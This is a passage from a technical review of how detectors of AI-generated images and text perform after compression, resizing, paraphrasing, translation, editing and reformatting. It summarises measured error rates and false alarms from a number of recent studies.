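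Good resizing software applies a more general form of this averaging, a *low-pass filter*, which keeps slow variation and removes variation too fine for the new size. A row of 100 pixels can hold at most 50 light-dark cycles, and the checkerboard has exactly 50. A row of 90 pixels can hold only 45, so even a 10% reduction removes the checkerboard. A coarser pattern with 30 cycles remains, but each cycle now covers 3 pixels instead of 3.3, and a detector that learned the old spacing may miss it. In the *TrueFake* tests, Facebook reduced a 4032-pixel photograph to 720 pixels, which kept only the lowest 18% of the frequency range.

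Enlarging a picture loses little information but rearranges it. A row enlarged from 100 to 110 pixels can hold 55 cycles, but the original picture contains at most 50, so the top 9% of the frequency range is nearly empty. The upturn that Li and colleagues describe therefore moves to a lower frequency than in their detector's training images. Because the new pixels are interpolated, an enlarged photograph also acquires regularities much like those in the row 10, 15, 20, 17, 14.

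The checkerboard survives cropping but may not survive the next JPEG save. A random crop keeps the old and new JPEG grids aligned only one time in 64, because the cut must fall on a multiple of eight pixels both horizontally and vertically.

Cropping also removes evidence. A 128-by-128 crop keeps a sixteenth of the pixels of a 512-by-512 picture. If every pixel supplies a small independent clue, the total signal shrinks 16-fold but the random variation only fourfold, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to a quarter of its original value. If the average scores of real and generated images were four standard deviations apart on full pictures, they would be one standard deviation apart on the crops, and the AUROC would fall from 0.998 to 0.76. Some detectors crop pictures themselves before analysing them, which loses evidence in the same way.

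### Saving a picture more than once

A second save with the same block grid and the same steps changes little, because a weight of 10 divided by a step of 10 is already a whole number. If the second save uses a different step, some values can go missing. For example, a first save with a step of 10 leaves only multiples of 10, and a second save with a step of 7 turns 10 into 7, 20 into 21, 30 into 28, 40 into 42, 50 into 49 and 60 into 63. The values 14, 35 and 56 never occur, although a picture saved once with a step of 7 would contain them. A detector trained on pictures saved once has had no chance to learn that such gaps are harmless.

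The coarsest save matters more than the order of the saves. Once a program has rounded both 12 and 13 to 10, no later save at a higher quality can separate them. A picture sent through several messaging services therefore tends to keep only the detail that survived the coarsest save, along with the marks left by all the others.

### How much damage a single step does

Mallet and colleagues measured these effects one at a time. They define a source to include the generator's settings and any later processing, so copies of the same generated picture saved at different JPEG qualities come from different sources. They used about 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images per source. They generated the images in colour at 512 by 512 pixels but ran the experiments on 128-by-128 greyscale versions, because detection was otherwise almost perfect and left little to compare.

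They used two types of neural network. EfficientNetV2 is convolutional and builds its analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while DaViT is a transformer and can also relate distant parts of a picture. The two gave consistent results. In the processing experiment, they trained DaViT to separate photographs from unprocessed Kandinsky 2.2 images, then tested it on images processed in each of nine ways.

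| Processing | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.27% |
| Enlarging by 10% | 4.08% |
| Sharpening | 4.16% |
| Shrinking by 10% | 6.15% |
| Denoising | 12.39% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 16.29% |
| Denoising, then sharpening | 16.86% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 22.27% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 25.59% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 27.98% |

Saving an image once as a JPEG at quality 90 multiplied the error by 13. In another experiment, a DaViT detector trained on Kandinsky images had errors of 9% to 20% on images from four other generators, so a single save can hurt detection about as much as a change of generator. The JPEG settings in the table are close to those that social platforms use. Denoising and sharpening together added 15.6 points of error, slightly more than the 14.0 points they added separately, so sharpening evidently does not restore what denoising removes.

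Resizing by 10% may have had only a mild effect partly because the detector was trained on similar changes. Mallet and colleagues randomly altered some of their training images by resizing them by up to 5%, rotating them slightly or adding noise, but never by JPEG compression.

Most of the added error is regret, the part that better training could remove. When the researchers included the processed images in training, the error at quality 60 fell to about 4%. The compressed images must therefore still contain usable evidence, unless the detector learned to recognize the compression itself.

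The table probably makes the detectors look better than they would be in practice, because Mallet and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for every test, as Giboulot and colleagues did in their steganalysis tests. An operator who keeps one threshold could do much worse.

Mallet and colleagues do not say whether they processed the photographs as well as the generated images. They treat the choice of photographs as outside the scope of their study, which suggests that they processed only the generated images. If so, the table measures how easily processed generated images pass for unprocessed photographs. It does not measure false alarms on processed photographs, which caused most of the performance loss in the tests by Gushchin and colleagues.

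### Tests with a fixed decision rule

Several experiments from 2026 come closer to ordinary use because they keep each detector's threshold fixed. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) introduces a detector called CuRe and compares it with four others on 20 sets of images from different generators and online platforms. The tests vary JPEG quality, image size or blur one at a time, without retraining any detector.

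CuRe's balanced accuracy was 92.80% at JPEG quality 100, 92.74% at quality 70 and 90.43% at quality 30. Its closest competitor, GAPL, had 91.30%, 85.78% and 74.68% at the same quality levels. The two detectors were almost equal on clean images but about 16 points apart on heavily compressed ones, so comparing them only on clean images would not have shown which was safer to use.

Resizing affected GAPL and DDA in opposite ways. GAPL's balanced accuracy rose slightly to 92.65% on pictures shrunk to half size but fell to 85.70% on pictures enlarged by half. DDA's fell from 85.00% to 75.42% at half size and rose to 86.87% on enlarged pictures. Enlarging and shrinking change the spacing and strength of fine patterns differently, so a detector's result on one is a poor guide to its result on the other. Balanced accuracy combines false alarms with missed detections, so these figures don't show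 whether resizing caused more errors on photographs or on generated pictures.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five published detectors on 12,095 images full of text, including receipts, tables, posters, charts and screenshots. About half were real and half came from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The detectors had no further training and used a threshold of 0.5. NPR was by far the most accurate, at 88.95%. It caught 81% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 3% of the real ones, while the other four caught between 8% and 17% of the generated images.

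After JPEG compression at quality 65, NPR detected almost none of the generated images in any of the six categories. Its accuracy was little better than the 49.5% that would come from labelling every image in the collection "real". Reducing the images to 112 by 112 pixels caused a moderate decline, and strong blurring had almost no effect.

The contrast between blur and JPEG is surprising if NPR depends on fine detail, because both remove it. One possible explanation is that blur weakens a fine pattern in proportion, while JPEG sets any weight smaller than half a step to exactly zero. Another is that NPR partly detected whether an image had been JPEG-compressed before. The generated images in *TextRich* were lossless PNG files, while some of the real ones had been JPEGs. Compressing the generated images would then have removed the difference.

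Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *DailyBench*. They collected about 92,000 photographs and other real pictures from the web, described each one in words, and had one of seven recent generators make a counterpart from the description. They retrained the detectors on images from a single generator, Qwen-Image, and kept a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the accuracy of six of the detectors, including their own, FPD. The last column shows accuracy under the strongest blur tested.

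| Detector | Main basis | Unprocessed | JPEG 90 | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD | Pretrained model (DINOv3) | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| DINO-Det | Pretrained model (DINOv3) | 92.6% | 93.2% | 90.8% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Effort | Pretrained model | 91.2% | 91.5% | 91.1% | 85.7% | 92.7% |
| UnivFD | Pretrained model (CLIP) | 79.0% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 70.9% | 80.8% |
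| NPR | Neighbouring pixels | 89.0% | 88.6% | 77.7% | 67.8% | 87.5% |
| DDA | Pretrained model (DINOv2) | 84.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 57.1% | 81.1% |

JPEG compression at quality 90 barely affected these detectors, whereas the detector of Mallet and colleagues lost 15 points. Jiang and colleagues used larger colour images, which contain more evidence, and web pictures that had probably already been compressed. Their detectors may also have been trained on compressed images. A claim that a detector "survives JPEG 90" therefore applies only to a particular combination of training data, image size and earlier processing.

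Robustness to one operation is a poor guide to robustness to another. NPR again withstood blur much better than compression, this time on a different collection and after retraining. Blur hurt other detectors more than compression did. B-Free, for example, fell from 91.8% to 85.1% at JPEG quality 50 but to 70.2% under strong blur.

Averages over generators hide how much more compression reduces accuracy on unfamiliar generators. At quality 50, FPD's accuracy fell only from 100.0% to 97.3% on pictures from the Qwen-Image family, which supplied its training images, but from 90.6% to 73.8% on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which it had not trained on. NPR lost 11 points on the Qwen-Image pictures and 27 on the Stable Diffusion ones, where it ended at 54.3%. This is probably because scores for unfamiliar generators start closer to the decision threshold, so a smaller loss of evidence is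 enough to misclassify a picture. A test that compresses only images from familiar generators will therefore underestimate the damage.

### Why pretrained vision models often lose less

The *DailyBench* figures fit a common observation that detectors built on large pretrained vision models withstand compression better than those built on local pixel patterns. Models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv3, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images, convert a picture into a list of numbers that mainly describes its content. These numbers have to be much the same for a sharp photograph of a dog and a compressed one for the model to be useful on web images. JPEG therefore hardly changes the measurements used by a classifier built on such a model, but it directly changes the differences between adjacent pixels that NPR uses.

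Features that are stable under compression are of limited value if they contain little evidence of an image's origin. UnivFD, which adds a simple classifier to a frozen CLIP model, lost only about 10 points between JPEG quality 100 and 30 in the CuRe comparison, but it started at 74.7%. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the pretrained model on real and generated images, which can make it sensitive to compression again. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* found that conventional training with "real" and "generated" labels made a vision model separate two JPEG quality levels more sharply than before.

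CuRe trains a model to estimate the proportions in random blends of a real and a generated picture. It then keeps only 128 of the model's 1,024 feature directions, chosen because they respond strongly to the change from real to generated and weakly to changes of content. The generated training pictures were also saved as JPEGs, like the real ones. Any of these choices might have contributed to CuRe's small loss under compression, since the comparison did not test them separately on compressed images.

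Li and colleagues found another way to limit the dependence on fragile detail. Their detector learns from the spectrum during training, but at test time it uses only the image and a pretrained vision model. On clean images, its balanced accuracy averaged 97.0%, compared with 96.0% when the spectrum was also an input at test time. It lost 2.4 points between JPEG quality 100 and 60, and 1.4 points when the researchers halved the size of the images. A detector can thus benefit from the highest frequencies in training without relying on them alone.

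Starting from a pretrained model does not guarantee robustness. DDA adapts a DINOv2 model, yet it lost 27 points at quality 50 in *DailyBench*, more than NPR did. In the CuRe comparison, which used its published version instead of retraining it, DDA lost 11 points at the same quality. The features a detector learns to use seem to matter at least as much as the model it starts from. The stronger detectors also differ from NPR in size and training method, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

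### When compression itself uses a neural network

Ordinary JPEG usually makes generated pictures look more like photographs to detectors, but JPEG AI can make photographs look more like generated pictures. JPEG AI is a standard for compressing images with neural networks, which the JPEG committee began developing in 2019. An encoder network turns a picture into a compact grid of numbers, a rounding step reduces their precision, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture. Manufacturers may adapt the encoder, but its output must work with the standard's decoder.

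JPEG AI uses the same kind of neural decoder that many image generators end with, so a photograph saved in this format has pixels produced by a neural network even though the scene is real. Li and colleagues observed the telltale upturn at the highest frequencies in pictures that had only passed through a generator's autoencoder. A detector that looks for signs of a neural decoder may therefore mislabel a real photograph as generated.

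*Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* measured how often this happens by compressing photographs and generated pictures at several rates, expressed in bits per pixel, while keeping each detector's threshold fixed. An uncompressed colour picture uses 24 bits per pixel. At 0.12 bits per pixel, a 12-megapixel photograph takes up about 183 kilobytes. The table shows the results on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, for a convolutional network that avoids shrinking the picture in its first layer to preserve fine traces.

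| Bits per pixel | Photographs flagged | Generated images missed | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 1% | 66% | 67% | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 1% | 65% | 67% | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 4% | 50% | 73% | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 8% | 39% | 77% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 74% | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 82% | 7% | 55% | 0.68 |
| 0.12 | 94% | 2% | 52% | 0.56 |

At the lowest rate, the detector flagged nearly every photograph, although the pictures still scored high on standard measures of visual quality. Compression had raised the detector's scores for both photographs and generated pictures. The drop in AUROC from 0.96 to 0.56 shows that it had also erased most of the difference between them, so a new threshold could not repair the detector. At 0.5 bits per pixel, balanced accuracy was higher than on the original files, because the detector had been missing two thirds of the generated images and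 now caught more of them. Balanced accuracy alone would therefore suggest that JPEG AI improved the detector, although the detector now flagged a third of all photographs.

Training on altered pictures can reduce the problem. Two versions of another detector differed only in how often their developers had blurred the training pictures or compressed them with ordinary JPEG. After JPEG AI compression to 0.12 bits per pixel, the version trained with 10% of pictures altered flagged 52% of COCO photographs as generated, and the version trained with 50% altered flagged 17%. The rates on the original files were 7% and 1%, so even the better version raised far more false alarms after compression.

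The researchers also tested NPR with ordinary JPEG, WebP and HEIC, common formats that use no neural network. All three made NPR miss far more generated images but did not increase its false alarms. The kind of error after compression depends on the codec as well as the detector. An operator who tested only ordinary JPEG would find the missed detections but not the false alarms that JPEG AI could cause.

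Tools that map edited regions within a picture are also vulnerable to compression. At low bit rates, two such tools, TruFor and MMFusion, marked many untouched pixels as manipulated. Their maps usually improved above 1.0 bit per pixel, but on some pictures the errors persisted even at 2.0.

When a picture is saved twice in JPEG AI, the harsher compression dominates, much as it does with ordinary JPEG. The detector in the table gave photographs compressed at 2.0 bits per pixel and then at 0.12 scores like those of photographs compressed once at 0.12. The scores stayed in the same high range when the researchers reversed the order. A detector can therefore still score a photograph as machine-made if it was once stored at a very low bit rate, even if every later copy is of high quality.

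## Text detectors after paraphrasing, correction and reformatting

A photograph can lose much of its fine detail and still look the same, but an essay's words are both its content and the detector's main evidence. Correcting, translating or rephrasing a text therefore directly changes what the detector measures. Changing only the spacing can do so too.

### How likelihood detectors score a sentence

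A likelihood detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The operator rarely knows which model might have written the text, so they usually score it with a different one, the *proxy model*. The proxy model gives each token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability based on the tokens before it. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, define a token's *surprisal* as minus the logarithm of this probability. In base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits.

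An editor might change "The new drug was highly effective" to "The new drug was remarkably effective". The table gives invented surprisals in bits. The "expected" columns give the average surprisal of the words the model might have chosen at that point.

| Word | Surprisal before | Expected before | Surprisal after | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| drug | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
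| was | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| highly / remarkably | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| effective | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 21 | 19 | 22 |

"Remarkably" is less likely here than "highly", so its surprisal is 3 bits higher. After "remarkably", the next word, "effective", is also less predictable. The average surprisal, which is the simplest likelihood score, rises from 3.0 to 3.8 bits per word, making the sentence look more human.

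Average surprisal alone is a poor guide, since a text on an unusual subject contains unlikely words no matter who wrote it. Newer detectors therefore compare observed surprisal with expected surprisal. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the observed total from the expected total and divides by the standard deviation of the total. If that standard deviation is 4 bits, the example sentence scores (21 − 15)/4 = 1.5 before the change and (22 − 19)/4 = 0.75 after it. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that scores of this kind averaged 1.43 for machine-written texts and about zero for human ones.

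Binoculars uses two closely related language models. It divides the text's average surprisal under one model by the surprisal expected from the other's predictions, whereas Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text, and *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) gives the cut-off as 0.901. If the two models agreed exactly, the ratio for the example sentence would rise from 15/21, or 0.71, to 19/22, or 0.86. One more substitution that added 2 bits would raise it to about 0.95, and the detector would classify the sentence as human-written.

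Replacing a few words can change a detector's score a lot because much of the evidence lies in the least predictable words. When Guo and colleagues scored only the least probable tokens of each text (about 15% of them), the AUROC of plain likelihood scoring rose by almost 25 points on average. Stock phrases that both people and machines use had been obscuring the difference between human and machine text. A rare synonym adds another improbable word to the small group of tokens that carries much of the evidence.

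Trained classifiers work differently. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. The researchers add an output layer to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and train the whole network on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a machine wrote a text. Like an image classifier, the network may use any difference between the classes, including layout, so its failures are harder to predict. When the researchers left one subject area out of the training data, the classifier rated many human texts from that area as almost certainly machine-written.

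### Transforming human and machine text alike

Most robustness tests transform only the machine-written texts and compare them with untouched human ones. If a transformation raises the detector's score for every text it touches, such a test will show better detection, although the detector would also flag more human writers. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) instead applies each change to both human and machine-written texts.

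They took 1,440 human and 720 machine-written texts from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They applied eleven changes to the RAID texts and seven to the DetectRL texts, and scored everything with nine detectors:

- Binoculars
- Fast-DetectGPT, with three different proxy models
- Lastde, which follows how the probabilities vary through a text
- log-likelihood, the plain average
- log-rank, which uses each word's place in the model's list of predictions
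- RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing program
- a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT answers

Shill and Nandi split the untouched human texts in half. For each detector, they set a threshold that flagged 1% of one half and checked it on the other, where the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% on RAID and 0.9% on DetectRL. They then kept the thresholds fixed, so any rise in false positives came from the changes to the text.

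In the one-sided comparison, AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and change, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. In the two-sided comparison, where both classes had undergone the same change, none of the 31 remained a significant gain, and 93 combinations were significantly worse than on untouched text.

The next table gives results for four of the detectors. Each cell shows the share of machine texts caught, then the share of human texts wrongly flagged after the same change.

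| Change | Binoculars | Log-likelihood | RADAR | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RAID:** none | 74% / 1% | 21% / 1% | 24% / 1% | 23% / 1% |
| Synonyms | 30% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 16% / 1% | 17% / 1% |
| Extra spaces | 62% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 13% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Extra paragraph breaks | 72% / 1% | 19% / 1% | 21% / 2% | 1% / 0% |
| Invisible characters | 80% / 62% | 95% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| **DetectRL:** none | 73% / 1% | 42% / 1% | 41% / 1% | 17% / 1% |
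| Back-translation | 9% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 43% / 37% | 7% / 0% |
| LLM polishing | 60% / 14% | 22% / 6% | 33% / 9% | 11% / 5% |
| Invisible characters | 36% / 31% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 2% | 0% / 0% |

### Synonyms and translation

The synonym test replaced about a fifth of the words in each text. As in the worked example, the replacements were usually less probable than the originals, so likelihood scores moved towards "human". The share of machine texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%. The two classifiers lost less than 0.03 in AUROC, probably because they respond more to style than to the probability of single words. Hardly any human texts crossed the threshold, so nearly all the new errors were missed machine texts.

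The scores of human texts shifted in the same direction, though not always as far. Shill and Nandi measured these shifts as a fraction of the original gap between the two classes' average scores. For Binoculars, synonyms shifted the scores of machine texts by 0.74 of the gap and those of human texts by 0.30. For log-likelihood the shifts were 0.93 and 0.77, so the distance between the classes hardly changed. The AUROC of log-likelihood was 0.75 on untouched texts and 0.73 when both classes contained synonyms, but 0.51 when only the machine texts did. The synonyms therefore left most of the evidence intact, and it appeared lost only when altered machine texts were compared with untouched human texts.

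Translation had the same effect, but stronger. The DetectRL texts had been translated from English into another language and back. The log-likelihood detector usually scored the translated machine texts as more human than untouched human texts, with an AUROC of 0.25. When Shill and Nandi compared them with translated human texts, the AUROC was 0.85, not far below the original 0.91. With the old threshold, log-likelihood caught 1% of the translated machine texts, but an operator who knew that a whole batch had been translated could regain much of the lost detection with a new threshold.

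RADAR reacted the opposite way. Its one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, which would normally count as an improvement, but it flagged 37% of the translated human texts and its two-sided AUROC was 0.554. RADAR was trained on automatically paraphrased text, so it may respond to automatic rewriting of any kind. Back-translation is an imperfect guide to how detectors would treat someone who drafts in Spanish and translates the draft into English, because that text is translated only once.

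### Paraphrasing: from evasion to a mixed picture

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues introduced DIPPER, a language model trained to paraphrase, and showed that paraphrasing with it let machine-written text evade the detectors of the time. Other researchers argued that this weakness was fundamental, and paraphrasing became the standard stress test. Shill and Nandi repeated the test by paraphrasing the RAID texts once with DIPPER.

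| Detector | AUROC, untouched | AUROC, machine text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | Machine texts caught, before and after | Human texts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74%, 68% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69%, 59% | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 0.763 | 0.907 | 0.74 | 58%, 53% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.66 | 38%, 26% | 7% |
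| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 41%, 18% | 1% |
| Log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 21%, 6% | 0% |
| Log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.68 | 23%, 7% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24%, 21% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23%, 19% | 7% |

After paraphrasing with DIPPER, the one-sided AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. Shill and Nandi attribute this to DIPPER replacing the original generator's signature with its own. Paraphrased human and machine texts both take on this signature, which explains why Fast-DetectGPT flagged up to 20% of the paraphrased human texts. Unlike synonym replacement, paraphrasing also made the two classes harder to separate. Every detector's two-sided AUROC was lower than on untouched text, so a new threshold could not recover all of the lost performance.

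The fall in detection did not carry over to DetectRL, where five of the nine detectors caught more machine texts after DIPPER, including Binoculars (from 73% to 78%) and RADAR (from 41% to 55%). The 2023 finding that a single DIPPER pass defeats detection therefore no longer holds for the better detectors. It still holds for plain log-likelihood on RAID, which caught 6% of the paraphrased texts.

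Other paraphrasers still cause serious losses. Shportko and Verbitsky put 201 machine-written texts through a commercial tool advertised as a way past detectors. They measured F1, which combines the share of machine texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Binoculars fell from 0.7497 to 0.5533, a fine-tuned RoBERTa from 0.7586 to 0.6594, and a detector based on five simple features, such as word length and punctuation, from 0.7207 to 0.6682. An ensemble of all three started highest, at 0.8061, and fell to 0.6716. Adding Binoculars to an ensemble improved its F1 on ordinary text but increased its loss under paraphrase. The sample was small, and results from a tool sold for evasion are weak evidence about what happens when someone rephrases a paragraph for clarity.

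Guo and colleagues used general-purpose models instead. They generated scientific text with GPT-5 and paraphrased it with either GPT-5 or Phi-2, a much smaller model, leaving the human texts unchanged. Paraphrasing with GPT-5 lowered the AUROC of every detector they tested by more than 10 points. Fast-DetectGPT fell from 81.7 to 64.5, and Uncertainty++, the strongest of their own detectors, fell from 94.1 to 77.6. Uncertainty++ also uses the *entropy* of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over possible next words, because replacing an unlikely word changes its probability sharply but changes the entropy at that point very little. This evidently did not protect the detector against a thorough rewrite.

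Classifiers also lose accuracy on rewritten text. The *HC3 Plus* collection contains ordinary answers to questions as well as translated, summarised and paraphrased text. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) kept each classifier's threshold fixed across both parts. Balanced accuracy fell from 98.3% on the ordinary answers to 86.0% on the rewritten text for a classifier built on the language model BERT, and from 99.5% to 86.6% for one built on RoBERTa. Training on paraphrases does not reliably solve the problem. In *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), it helped slightly on the rewritten part of HC3 Plus but made the detector less robust on other collections.

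Paraphrasing can make machine text harder or easier to detect, depending partly on the paraphraser. DIPPER's output is predictable to Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, while GPT-5's rewrites are less predictable to an older proxy model. The effect also depends on the detector, and no paraphraser is the hardest for all of them. In tests by Guo and colleagues, paraphrasing with Phi-2 lowered the score of plain likelihood scoring by 24 points and that of Lastde by only 3, while paraphrasing with GPT-5 lowered them by 11 and 12.

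The choice of metric explains the rest of the apparent contradiction. On RAID, DIPPER raised some very low scores for machine-generated text and lowered some very high ones. Raising the low scores increases AUROC, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate depends only on the highest scores. Studies also differ in what they count as machine-generated. Shen and colleagues report that paraphrasing lowered a RoBERTa classifier's AUROC from 0.982 to 0.782, but their test counted every paraphrased text as machine-generated, even when a human wrote the original.

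The mix of generators in a test collection can affect a detector's results more than these transformations do. On RAID, Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.430 on one setting of MPT, an older model. For eight of the nine detectors, the gap between the easiest and hardest generator was larger than the worst loss from any transformation.

### Correction and polishing

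Correcting a human text improves the writing without changing who wrote it. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, measured the effect on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, using the original and professionally edited versions of each. The editors corrected grammar and punctuation, chose better words and restructured sentences. The editing company's rules allowed them to use AI tools only to catch mechanical errors. One of the researchers works for the company.

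For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when AI authorship was very unlikely, the same edits pushed detectors in different directions:

| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ (a variant of Lastde) | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE (classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR (classifier) | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa (classifier) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
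| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing probably made the prose more predictable to a language model, which would explain the rise for Fast-DetectGPT. The MAGE classifier may have associated the awkward phrasing of the originals with machines. Scores generally moved further the more an editor changed. Park and colleagues used the detectors as released, and some of the thresholds were clearly unsuitable for academic prose. Log-rank flagged every manuscript before and after editing, so editing could not worsen its result.

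These figures also qualify Liang and colleagues' well-known 2023 finding that detectors flagged more than 60% of English essays by non-native speakers. Some detectors still flag nearly all such writing, while Binoculars flagged almost none of these manuscripts. Professional editing doesn't reliably protect the writer either, since it raises the risk of being flagged by one detector and lowers it with another.

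Polishing by a language model has a larger effect than translation. On DetectRL, all nine detectors caught fewer of the polished machine texts than of the originals, and they flagged between 5% and 14% of the polished human texts. Polishing lowered Binoculars' two-sided AUROC from 0.96 to 0.75 and log-likelihood's from 0.91 to 0.68, whereas translation lowered log-likelihood's by only 0.06. Polishing gives human and machine texts the same model's style, so it removes much of the difference that translation leaves in place.

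The commercial detectors in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* flagged edited abstracts more often than untouched ones, and they flagged none of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Gemini 3 Flash edited the abstracts, and the prompt asked it to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, so the results don't show how correcting only the grammar would affect detection. Among edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 92% in theology and 74% in chemistry. Raising its threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the overall rate for those years only from 85% to 80%.

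Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separated the origin of a text from its final wording. They started with 1,800 human texts, had four language models write new texts on the same topics, and had each model rewrite both the human texts and its own. Thresholds again allowed 1% false positives on untouched human text.

| Share flagged | Written by a model | Model's text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
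|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Binoculars looks unreliable on the rewritten human texts whether or not they should be flagged. Perrone and Romano count them as cases a detector should catch, and by that standard Binoculars missed 85% of them. An institution that allows AI editing would instead count the flagged texts as false accusations, at 15 times the intended rate for Binoculars and 31 times for Fast-DetectGPT.

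The comparison does not prove that human origin alone protects a text, because models changed the human texts more heavily than their own, altering about 60% of the tokens instead of 35%. They also shortened the human texts by a fifth on average, although the prompt asked them to keep the length about the same. These changes are arguably too large for the transformation to count as benign.

Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) tested eleven detectors in *PADBen* and found a similar asymmetry. The detectors did better on machine text that a model had paraphrased than on human text that a model had paraphrased. Those that need no training did poorly on all five tasks, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.59 for Binoculars and from 0.48 to 0.79 for Fast-DetectGPT. Many of the test items were single sentences, which give a likelihood detector few tokens to average over.

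AI editing may change a text in different ways than AI generation does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compares human texts, texts written by eight models, and 273,420 AI-edited versions of human texts, with edits ranging from grammar correction to paraphrasing. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human texts, by about two standard deviations, and a more even spread of word frequencies, by about one. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied, and it made word frequencies less even. Its main effect was on lexical density, the share of words that carry content, which did little to distinguish generated texts from human ones. A detector trained only on generated text may therefore rely on the wrong features when applied to edited text.

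### Spacing, invisible characters and clean-up

Reformatting can lower detection rates without changing any words. The RoBERTa classifier in the two-sided study caught 23% of untouched machine texts, 1% of those with added paragraph breaks, and none with extra spaces between words. It also flagged no human texts with extra spaces, so it seems to have learned to treat them as a sign of human writing. Binoculars' detection rate fell by 2 points with the paragraph breaks and 12 with the spaces.

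Invisible characters, which text can pick up from web pages and word processors, do much more damage. They change how the detector's software splits the text into tokens. Log-likelihood's AUROC on RAID rose from 0.752 to 0.996 in the one-sided test, but the two-sided figure was only 0.576 because the detector also flagged 98% of the human texts that contained the characters. Log-rank flagged 81% of them and Binoculars 62%. On DetectRL, log-likelihood and log-rank flagged all 1,440 human texts. One possible reason is that a model soon learns to predict a character that keeps recurring, which makes the whole text look predictable. The classifiers, by contrast, caught almost no machine text.

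A detector that performs better on untouched texts can wrongly flag more human texts that contain invisible characters. Fast-DetectGPT with the proxy model GPT-Neo flagged 2% of the human RAID texts containing such characters. Its developers recommend a pair of larger Falcon models, which separated untouched human and machine texts better (an AUROC of 0.854 instead of 0.828) but flagged 99.9% of the human texts containing invisible characters.

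Software can reverse these changes. Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters, collapsed repeated spaces, replaced look-alike letters from other alphabets with their Latin equivalents, and converted the text to a standard Unicode form. Removing the invisible characters restored 97% of the affected texts exactly and cut the log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate from 98.5% to 1.0%. Collapsing spaces returned detection to between 90% and 100% of its original level for all nine detectors, and replacing look-alike letters returned it to between 86% and 104%.

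Clean-up is also a transformation, and too much of it causes new errors. A table of 47 look-alike letters, chosen to fit the substitutions in the test, altered 3% of the untouched RAID texts and raised no detector's false-positive rate. The full Unicode list of 1,861 entries altered 15% of them and raised the false-positive rate of four of the nine detectors. For example, the full list can turn a look-alike capital I into a lower-case l, which introduces a misspelling.

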